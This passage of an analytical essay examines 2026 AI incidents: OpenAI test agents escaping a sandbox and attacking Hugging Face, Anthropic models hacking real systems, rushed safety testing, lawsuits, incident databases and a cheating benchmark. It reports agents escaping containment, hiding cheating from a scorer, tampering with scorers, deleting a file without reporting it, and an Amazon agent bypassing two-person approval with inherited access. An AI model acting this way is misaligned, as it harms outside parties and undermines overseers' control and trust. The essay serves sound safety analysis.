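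Haldar's argument also doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, only how OpenAI could have stopped them with a stronger harness. Some of the resistance to asking why they attacked is a reaction to how people have told the story. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, relays an objection from Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, to a popular retelling that described the agents as civilisations that rose and fell. Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and concluded that testing and sandboxes need to improve massively. We can still ask what the training had reinforced without describing the agents as civilisations.

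Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, holds that better engineering will not be enough. His argument began with an earlier case, which OpenAI revealed the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The company had shut down a different internal model that had escaped its sandbox. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon wrote that taking a popular system offline for testing, even though this set back the company's own progress, "bodes quite well for safety". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, replied that repeated testing helps if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that "you are sitting on a time bomb" if they use it only to patch one symptom after another.

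The July repair supports Mowshowitz on containment, because agents found new routes within about a day of OpenAI blocking the known ones. It is weaker evidence about training, because OpenAI had rebuilt a service and had not tried to change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has since started training agents to recognise broken tasks, stop safely, and distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. If models trained this way behave well in situations unlike those in their training, Mowshowitz's pessimism will look overdone.

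*More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* also argues that a plan for controlling AI is a bad one if it fails whenever somebody misjudges an alarm, because people are incompetent all the time. This is a response to those who call OpenAI's lapse unbelievable incompetence and infer that a competent developer would be safe. The argument doesn't show that alignment is hard, but it does mean that a developer needs a larger margin of safety than its own description of its procedures would suggest.

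### Was OpenAI racing?

People close to OpenAI told reporters that they blamed competition for the incident. None of the chatbot post-mortems includes such an account. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been using increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic to build the best hacking capabilities. The newspaper attributed this to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. Some of them said that after models escaped in earlier tests, the company was warned that its approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. One person blamed "a mix of the race being extremely fast" and other factors, including poor preparation and underestimating the model.

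This is better evidence of race pressure than a late night or a missed deadline, because the sources name the rival and describe what it led OpenAI to do. However, they are anonymous and were speaking about training. Nothing they said explains why OpenAI left its monitors off these tests or why the on-call staff let the run continue in June. Competition might have affected monitoring indirectly, since monitoring uses computing power that a company could otherwise use for training. Someone with access to OpenAI's budget requests could check whether a team had asked for monitoring on these tests and been refused.

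The launch date of GPT-5.6 Sol may have influenced the decision to restart on 7 July. Sol was one of the models under test, and OpenAI published its system card two days after the restart. If the launch date did influence the decision, there should be messages that mention it, but none has become public. One would also expect a two-day repair from a team that thought it was dealing with an ordinary security flaw.

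The incident also set off an argument about whether a company in OpenAI's position could have slowed down even if it had wanted to. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander describes an exchange between Roon and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. Roon doubted that one company could usefully slow down alone, while Irving pointed out that specific plans exist for a worldwide slowdown. Alexander sided more with Roon and guessed that removing any one company would slow the field by less than 10 percent, since its staff and funding would go elsewhere. Irving told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough, though he thought it would be hard to get.

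The disagreement is about the pace of AI development in general and has little bearing on the cause of this incident. Roon's doubts might justify continuing to train powerful models, but they do not explain a decision to leave a hacking test unmonitored, since OpenAI could have turned on the monitors without leaving the race.

### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood had unusually good access to the agents. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and arranged conversations with staff, and they took no payment. But OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and almost all of their data came from that week. The inquiry's scope excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation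 and OpenAI's plans for repair. Greenblatt adds that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

The independent evidence therefore covers the agents' behaviour in detail, with quotations, but very little of the company's. Public information about the alarms in May and June comes from OpenAI, unnamed employees and an opponent in court. This imbalance could mislead readers who judge the evidence by its volume. There is no public record of the conversation in which somebody decided not to stop the test, and investigators would need that kind of record to judge developer practice.

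California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before July, and that it answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

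OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report and its strengthened safeguards, and accused the state of singling it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the dispute.

Some of the allegations overlap with what OpenAI has already admitted, including the missing safeguards and the early sightings. The figure of 80 losses of control is new, and it bears on the company's claim that the incident was rare. OpenAI reviewed millions of agent runs after July, so 80 could be a tiny share of them and still mean that the people on call dealt with such events regularly. The figure is hard to interpret further without knowing what counted as a loss of control or how serious the cases were. The state also has a legal reason to prefer carelessness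 as the explanation, while OpenAI has one to prefer a problem shared by the whole field.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

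Anthropic's containment failure was more basic than OpenAI's, because its models had a working outside connection from the start, while OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get out. An engineer can check for such a connection in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before running a hacking test.

Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating from an automated scorer. The models in the four cases had been falsely told that nothing around them was real. This gave them a reason to explain the evidence away, so the incidents are a weaker guide to what they would do when correctly informed.

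### The three questions for both companies

The two companies come out differently on detection, containment and prevention:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable with a known safeguard? | Yes. Staff saw the problem in late May and on 27 June but did not act on it | Yes. A connection check would have found the open link |
| Containable with a known safeguard? | Very probably. Cutting outbound access was possible on 5 July | Yes. The same check, followed by closing the link |
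| Preventable with known training methods? | Unclear. OpenAI had methods it was not using widely, and nobody has shown that they would have been enough | Unclear. The models had been misinformed, but they also ignored evidence |

People at OpenAI had the relevant facts but no rule for when to stop a run and who could order it, so more testing would not have helped much with detection. Under a rule the company has since written, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Such a rule would have applied to the alarm of 27 June, and following it does not require knowing how to align a model.

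OpenAI says that many of its improved training methods were "in development well before the incident" and that it is now applying them more broadly. If these methods work, the company could have prevented at least some of the behaviour, and its failure to use them sooner reflects its development practice. If they only teach agents to avoid the particular offences of July, the company did not know how to fix the behaviour.

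Confirming that OpenAI was careless gives little reason to doubt that there was also a technical problem. An unmonitored sandbox causes harm only if the agents inside it try to get out, and an open internet connection only if a model uses it to attack something. In both cases the harm required both carelessness and bad model behavior, as in the earlier example of a bad tendency and switched-off monitoring, so confirming the carelessness makes a hard training problem slightly more likely, if anything. The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of ExploitGym on OpenAI's retrained models, with the protective prompt removed and the sandbox properly sealed.

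## Testimony and records of shortened or skipped testing

METR and Redwood saw much of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but very little of how the company's staff made decisions. More is public about OpenAI's earlier decision to launch GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 after about a week of safety tests.

### The GPT-4o launch

The launch was the first big trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, three unnamed people said that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressed to rush the tests to meet it. Staff received invitations to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

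*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) adds details from other unnamed sources. Teams had nine days, and some people worked more than 20 hours a day. They begged Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had delayed launches for safety teams before, but this time she said the date could not change. The sources said OpenAI chose 13 May to upstage Google, which was due to present new AI products at its developer conference the next day.

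OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" and that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that one week had been enough. The team had spent the previous weeks on dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

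This plan makes the story about the party much less damaging, since OpenAI was going to launch something whatever the tests found. But it also means that OpenAI had fixed the date without settling which model it would launch, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that readiness alone decides the timing. The same team member conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Because he was defending the tests, his admission is better evidence of haste than anything the critics said. The claim about Google is weaker because it rests on unnamed sources and a suggestive date, and a company can time a launch to annoy a rival without cutting its tests.

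It is unclear whether the short test missed anything. Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass. According to Kahn and colleagues, the safety team judged the model safe on preliminary results, with some of the work unfinished or unverified at launch. A researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do things. Under OpenAI's rules, a "high" score would have barred the release. The company says the later tests had a methodological flaw and the true score was "medium", which outsiders could judge if it published both sets of results. OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. NASA's managers reasoned the same way about foam strikes.

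Four months after GPT-4o, OpenAI launched a preview of o1, its first model built for extended reasoning. Kahn and colleagues report that many teams thought it wasn't ready, and that staff were still refining its responses after the launch, work they normally finish beforehand. Two members of the board's safety committee said that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely. The source who described the dispute said Sam Altman was in a hurry to show investors that OpenAI still led the field. Pressure to raise money can't be cleanly separated from race pressure here, because the investors cared about OpenAI's position in the race.

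### From news reports to lawsuits

Families began suing OpenAI in 2025 over suicides that they blame on ChatGPT. In June 2026 Florida sued the company and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and helped people plan murders. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses the GPT-4o launch as an example of OpenAI putting profit before safety, but it goes further than the reporting does:

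| Allegation about the launch | Support in the news reports |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week | Strong. A member of the preparedness team confirmed it |
| Proper testing would have taken months | Weak. An earlier model, GPT-4, had six months, but nobody quoted says GPT-4o needed as long |
| OpenAI moved the launch forward because of Google | Partial. Unnamed sources say it picked the date to upstage Google, but not that it had planned a later one |
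| Altman personally overruled the safety staff | None. Kahn and colleagues' source says the staff asked Murati, and she refused |
| The rushed review led two senior researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to resign | Only the timing. Both left within days of the launch, and Leike's public complaint was about the company's priorities in general |

It matters whether a launch was moved forward or merely set for a provocative date, because moving a date in response to a rival is one of the clearest signs of race pressure. Florida may have evidence that it has not yet shown. But apart from the defendants' own public statements, it pleads its facts "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

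Several lawsuits repeat the same allegations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed in San Francisco for Michael Lines, also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team, and it uses the same anonymous remark about the party. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. An allegation that appears in all eight complaints therefore counts only once as evidence.

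Lawsuits can still produce better evidence later if they survive long enough, because courts can make a company hand over internal messages and its managers testify under oath. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the families were still finding out in late 2026 whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all.

### Would more time have caught the harm?

Even if every allegation about the launch is true, the plaintiffs would still have to connect a hurried week of testing in May 2024 with injuries that mostly came much later. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, attempted suicide on 28 March 2025, after weeks in which GPT-4o had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. He alleges in his complaint that updates to the model in November 2024 and January 2025 made the chatbot more emotionally engaging. The version he was using did not exist when OpenAI ran the rushed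 tests. OpenAI released the update known for its sycophancy four weeks after his attempt, so he cannot blame that update either.

The framework's tests were also designed to detect a different kind of harm. OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm many people. With another month, the testers would presumably have looked more carefully for signs of such risks. The persuasion test came closest to the harm in these lawsuits, but Lines brought the delusion to the conversation himself and the chatbot agreed with it, which a model can do even if it is poor at persuasion.

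A more relevant test would simulate weeks of conversation with somebody who is losing touch with reality, and the company would repeat it before each update. Parts of this are easy. Florida's complaint describes how Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, examined ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, whom it had convinced that he had made a momentous mathematical discovery. Adler found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent. OpenAI could have made the same count on simulated conversations before releasing an update. So a known safeguard was probably missing, but nobody had put this test on the list, and more time for the existing list would not have led OpenAI to run it. Haste could still have contributed to the gap, because a hurried team has less time to think of new tests, but none of the staff quoted about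 the launch says so.

Launch tests have even less to do with a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The shooter had discussed guns and mass shootings with ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. No pre-release test can reveal what one customer will do a year later. Monitoring conversations might, but the complaints about a hurried launch do not address monitoring.

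### From months to days

OpenAI told the Post in July 2024 that it would allow more time for testing in future. Nine months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 and that one current tester called the new pace "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that staff could not easily find out what the company had promised or whether it had kept the promise.

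Vaughan's work on Challenger suggests looking for records like this one, which cover the same practice over several years. Testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 to a week for GPT-4o and days in 2025, which looks like a standard slipping until the exception becomes normal. The preparedness team member had told the Post that after GPT-4o his colleagues said, "Let's not do it again." However, duration is a crude measure, because software can now run in an afternoon what once took people weeks, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. A list of the tests that OpenAI dropped would be more informative than the number of days.

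Outside evaluators' access has varied with the question they were asking. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 to assess how well it could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented this with its own tests. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again used direct access to the model and some company information. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of both assessments before METR signed off on them.

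METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was much deeper. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These figures concern Anthropic, so they aren't evidence of whether OpenAI has given testers more time since 2025.

The study's main result is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At double speed, a month of testing holds back as much progress as two months did at the old rate. Unless a company's lead over its rivals has also grown, careful testing now uses up more of that lead, and the race models predict that the company will do less of it.

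### Safety frameworks and who interprets them

A company that breaks its own published rule has almost by definition skipped a known safeguard. In California it may also have broken the law, because SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes what may be the first test of SB 53.

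In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The framework calls for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are required only when the risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

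The Midas Project's best argument is that, even on OpenAI's reading of the rule, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex while unsure whether the safeguards were required. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of whether a model can work independently over long periods, so it relied on substitute measures and its experts' judgement. Its previous, weaker model had already led public rankings for completing tasks without help. It also looks bad that OpenAI clarified its rule in the report on the first model the rule might apply to, whatever the drafters originally meant. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding on the allegation is publicly known. The state's November lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face attack, and no known incident involves the safeguards that OpenAI allegedly left out.

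The same problem came up after that attack, when experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might have crossed another of the framework's limits, which applies to models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". Nobody could say for certain whether the flaws in the package service were severe enough to count. When the rules are vague, the company that would have to delay its product also decides whether it has crossed a limit.

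Late safety reports are easier to establish than shortened or skipped testing, but they are weaker evidence about developer practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". A week later, Fortune (2025) found that it had still not appeared. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published its report on its Deep Research model weeks late. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. Without a report, outsiders can't check a developer's tests, but the developer may still have run them, as Google said it had.

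In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

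The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but Anthropic's rules include an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that by November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold "has already been crossed". This is evidence that a company under pressure may describe a borderline result in the more convenient way. METR did not find that Anthropic had skipped a test, and nobody was hurt.

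Competition did affect how much of this the public could check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason on safety as well as business grounds. But outsiders can see little of the data, so they have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

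Anthropic also volunteered in its August report that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary. An eleven-month oversight looks more like incompetence than haste, because no launch deadline lasts that long. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was slightly reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. Companies that publish less may have similar, undisclosed gaps.

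### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI until he resigned in May 2024, days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Florida's complaint, drawing on a New Yorker article, also quotes an email in which he told the board that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". The email describes revenue pressure and does not mention a rival. The article reports that the company had promised his team 20 percent of its computing power and delivered 1 to 2 percent. This allegation is more useful than his remark about products because OpenAI's records could prove or disprove it.

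William Saunders, a former colleague on the same team, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. He left in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o launched, so his testimony is not about that launch, though lawyers have quoted it as if it were. It does suggest that the rush in May was not an isolated case.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) says he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs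 to. Robinson's job would have put him in a good position to know if a report had described a test that nobody ran properly, but there is no public list of the events behind his criticism.

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni are harder to interpret because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the cause. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), reports that they reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he regarded talking to METR as part of his job. OpenAI says the firings were unrelated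 to raising safety concerns.

A company can have a legitimate secrecy rule and still enforce it most eagerly against people who embarrass it. It would help to know how OpenAI treats employees who mishandle information unrelated to safety. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the three fear that other staff have become less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, outsiders can infer less from the silence of those who remain.

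People who speak out have motives, as companies do. Leike went to work for Anthropic, a direct competitor. Someone who resigned over safety also has reason to remember the company as worse than it was, because that justifies resigning. But employees often give up money when they leave, and Kahn and colleagues' sources asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements. These sacrifices and risks make it likely that critics mean what they say, though they may still be wrong about whether a particular test was adequate.

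The number of critics is a poor guide to how many people agree with them. Imagine a company with 200 safety staff, in which each unhappy employee has a 20 percent chance of going public and contented ones never do. If only 10 of the 200 are unhappy, the chance of at least one public critic is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

If 100 employees are unhappy, at least one will almost certainly criticize the company publicly. A single public critic therefore multiplies the odds that half the staff are unhappy, rather than a twentieth, by only about 1.1. Many critics would be stronger evidence if they had reached their opinions independently. The details a critic can give matter more than the number of critics. One person with a dated test plan and a message cancelling part of it would be stronger evidence than ten who say the culture is bad.

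Satisfied staff have less reason to talk to a reporter, though Kahn and colleagues found some employees who were happy with OpenAI's direction and hoped that, as coworkers they considered too worried left, there would be fewer arguments. Nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned in the preceding six months. As cautious people leave, whether in disgust or because outsiders urged them to, the remaining staff will sound more content even if testing gets worse.

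### From haste to a particular incident

To blame an incident on racing, an investigator has to establish that a rival affected the schedule, that the schedule cut a check, and that the check would have exposed the fault. The GPT-4o launch is strong on the second point. Suppose a reader of the evidence gives the first an 80 percent chance, the second 95 percent, and the third 10 percent for an injury like Michael Lines's, each figure assuming that the earlier points hold. The chance that all three are true is then

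0.80 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.076

or about 8 percent. The 10 percent is a guess, but even doubling it leaves the full chain improbable. Better proof of Google's influence would barely help the plaintiffs, since raising the first figure to 100 percent brings the total only to 9.5 percent. They need to find the fault in the original model, along with a test for it that OpenAI had planned and then dropped.

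The missing monitors probably did matter in the Hugging Face attack, but no public document or witness has yet linked the decision to leave them off to a competitor.

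## Incident databases and comparisons between developers

Lawsuits and post-mortems concern a few companies at moments when something went badly wrong. A large collection of incidents could show whether the same organisational faults recur. Tests that give several developers' models identical tasks could show whether some developers handle the same problem better than others.

### How the databases gather cases

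The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) modeled it on aviation's shared accident records. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form. Editors review submissions and group reports about the same event into one entry. To qualify, an event needs only a plausible argument that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, with between 1 and 58 reports each. Most submitters had sent only one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. The collection therefore partly reflects what a few people happen to read.

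A second repository, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also draws on public sources but includes controversies as well as harms. By 17 June 2026 it held 2,249 records and AIID held 1,505. The two overlap less than one might expect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared entries with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from AIID, and found only six events in both.

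The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies AIID's entries by the kind and severity of harm, whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether anyone intended it, and whether it came before or after release. Because the tracker collects no cases of its own, any event that AIID's editors missed is also missing from MIT's charts.

AIID has fields for the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the people harmed. These identify the company but contain nothing about how it tested the system. In 2023 the editors began tagging official responses, hoping that companies would supply the missing detail. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8 percent of new incidents since then had an official response. Even when a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, many incidents drew few formal responses or none.

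### What the coding studies counted

Several research groups have sorted incidents by what went wrong, but none of the schemes described here has a category for a company's decisions about testing, staffing or release dates.

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into 12 ways in which the interaction between a person and an AI agent can break down. They rejected 68 other candidates because the harm arose outside that interaction, for instance solely from a company's data practices, so their rules removed some organisational failures before the coding began. Two of the researchers independently screened 50 candidates and reached a kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what luck would produce:

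κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.85 means the two coders agreed on 92.5 percent of cases, if they would have agreed on half by chance. This is high, but they were judging which incidents belonged in the study, which is easier to agree on than why the incidents happened. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 entries that their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total.

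*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents and recorded real harm to someone in 38 percent of them, but that percentage depends almost entirely on the mix of sources. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. Including more security bulletins would have lowered the percentage even if agents had behaved the same way.

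A second person checked every label in the registry but could see the first person's choices, so Kumar and colleagues do not report a measure of agreement. They also chose not to analyse whether safeguards had worked, because too few sources contained that information. Without it, readers can't tell whether a known safeguard would have stopped an incident.

Other collections describe the agent in more detail but leave out the company. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user complaints, which a language model sorted by type of misbehaviour. The most common label was "overeagerness", applied to 43 percent of them.

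Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) came closest to studying developer practice, because they asked developers about it. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, they interviewed 16 people who build products on pre-trained models, surveyed 86, and compared their concerns with 874 AIID incidents. Most of the developers knew the risks well, but their early checks were often inadequate, especially when they chose a model. Their main complaint was a lack of concrete guidance. This sounds more like incompetence than race pressure, though developers may prefer to blame missing guidance for their own shortcuts. The results also apply more to the customers of companies like OpenAI than to those companies themselves.

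### Why "most failures are organisational" is a weak finding

A researcher could make most AI failures look organisational by choosing the right categories. Wang and colleagues describe a case at Amazon in which an agent called Kiro was supposed to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Someone classifying this incident could record either that the agent exceeded its authority or that somebody gave it an engineer's access without checking what it could bypass, depending on whether their categories describe agents or companies.

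Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues discuss as a precedent. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Investigators who applied it to AI would probably find an organisational cause in nearly every incident, since somebody always chose to release the system. They would therefore learn very little about any particular release from that finding.

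The scheme works in aviation because investigators can interview the crew and read the maintenance records. AI incidents rarely get that treatment, but Richards and colleagues describe an exception, the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Transport regulators published their investigations, and the researcher Macrae used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Most entries in the databases consist of news stories, and the reporters could see what the system did but not the decision to approve it. A count of organisational causes would therefore be highest in the industries with the best investigators.

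Perrow's complaint about missing uneventful cases applies here too. Suppose coders found that companies had skipped a safety review before 60 of 80 incidents. If companies also skip that review before 75 percent of their uneventful launches, skipping it made no difference. If they skip it before only 25 percent of them, a skipped review multiplies the odds of an incident by nine. Incident records alone can't distinguish these two possibilities, and no database records how often companies skip the review before uneventful launches.

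### The same test for every developer

Comparing models on a common test avoids part of this problem, because the testers include models that have never caused a known incident. If developers face the same technical problem with similar tools, large differences between their failure rates suggest that their practices differ, while failures that even the best developer cannot eliminate suggest that the problem is hard.

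In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own safety tests. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

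| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 percent |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 percent |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 percent |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 percent |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent |

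Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models that cheat in less than 5 percent of runs, so a rate above 50 percent is far worse than the best current methods can achieve. Developers could also have measured how often their models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026) describes a set of tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and reports tests of 13 leading models. A developer could have built a similar benchmark for a small fraction of the cost of training a model.

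It is less certain that the developers had similar tools for prevention. Companies keep some of their training methods secret, so xAI may not know how OpenAI lowered its rate. If only OpenAI knows the technique, it is not a known safeguard for other developers. The table is therefore stronger evidence that xAI and Google released models with a detectable fault than that they could have removed it through training.

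### Google against Google

The gap between Google's own models is almost as striking as the gap between companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google released them within a few months of each other. The company's culture can't have changed that much in one autumn, so something else must explain most of the difference.

One possible explanation is that a weaker model might cheat more because it runs out of honest options sooner. This would fit the ExploitGym test, where OpenAI's agents turned to the message board mainly for tasks that no model had solved. But Flash is not obviously weak, since Plumb (2026), in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, reports that it beat many larger models on a coding benchmark at far lower cost. Gray Swan could test the explanation by comparing the two models only on scenarios that both can complete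 honestly.

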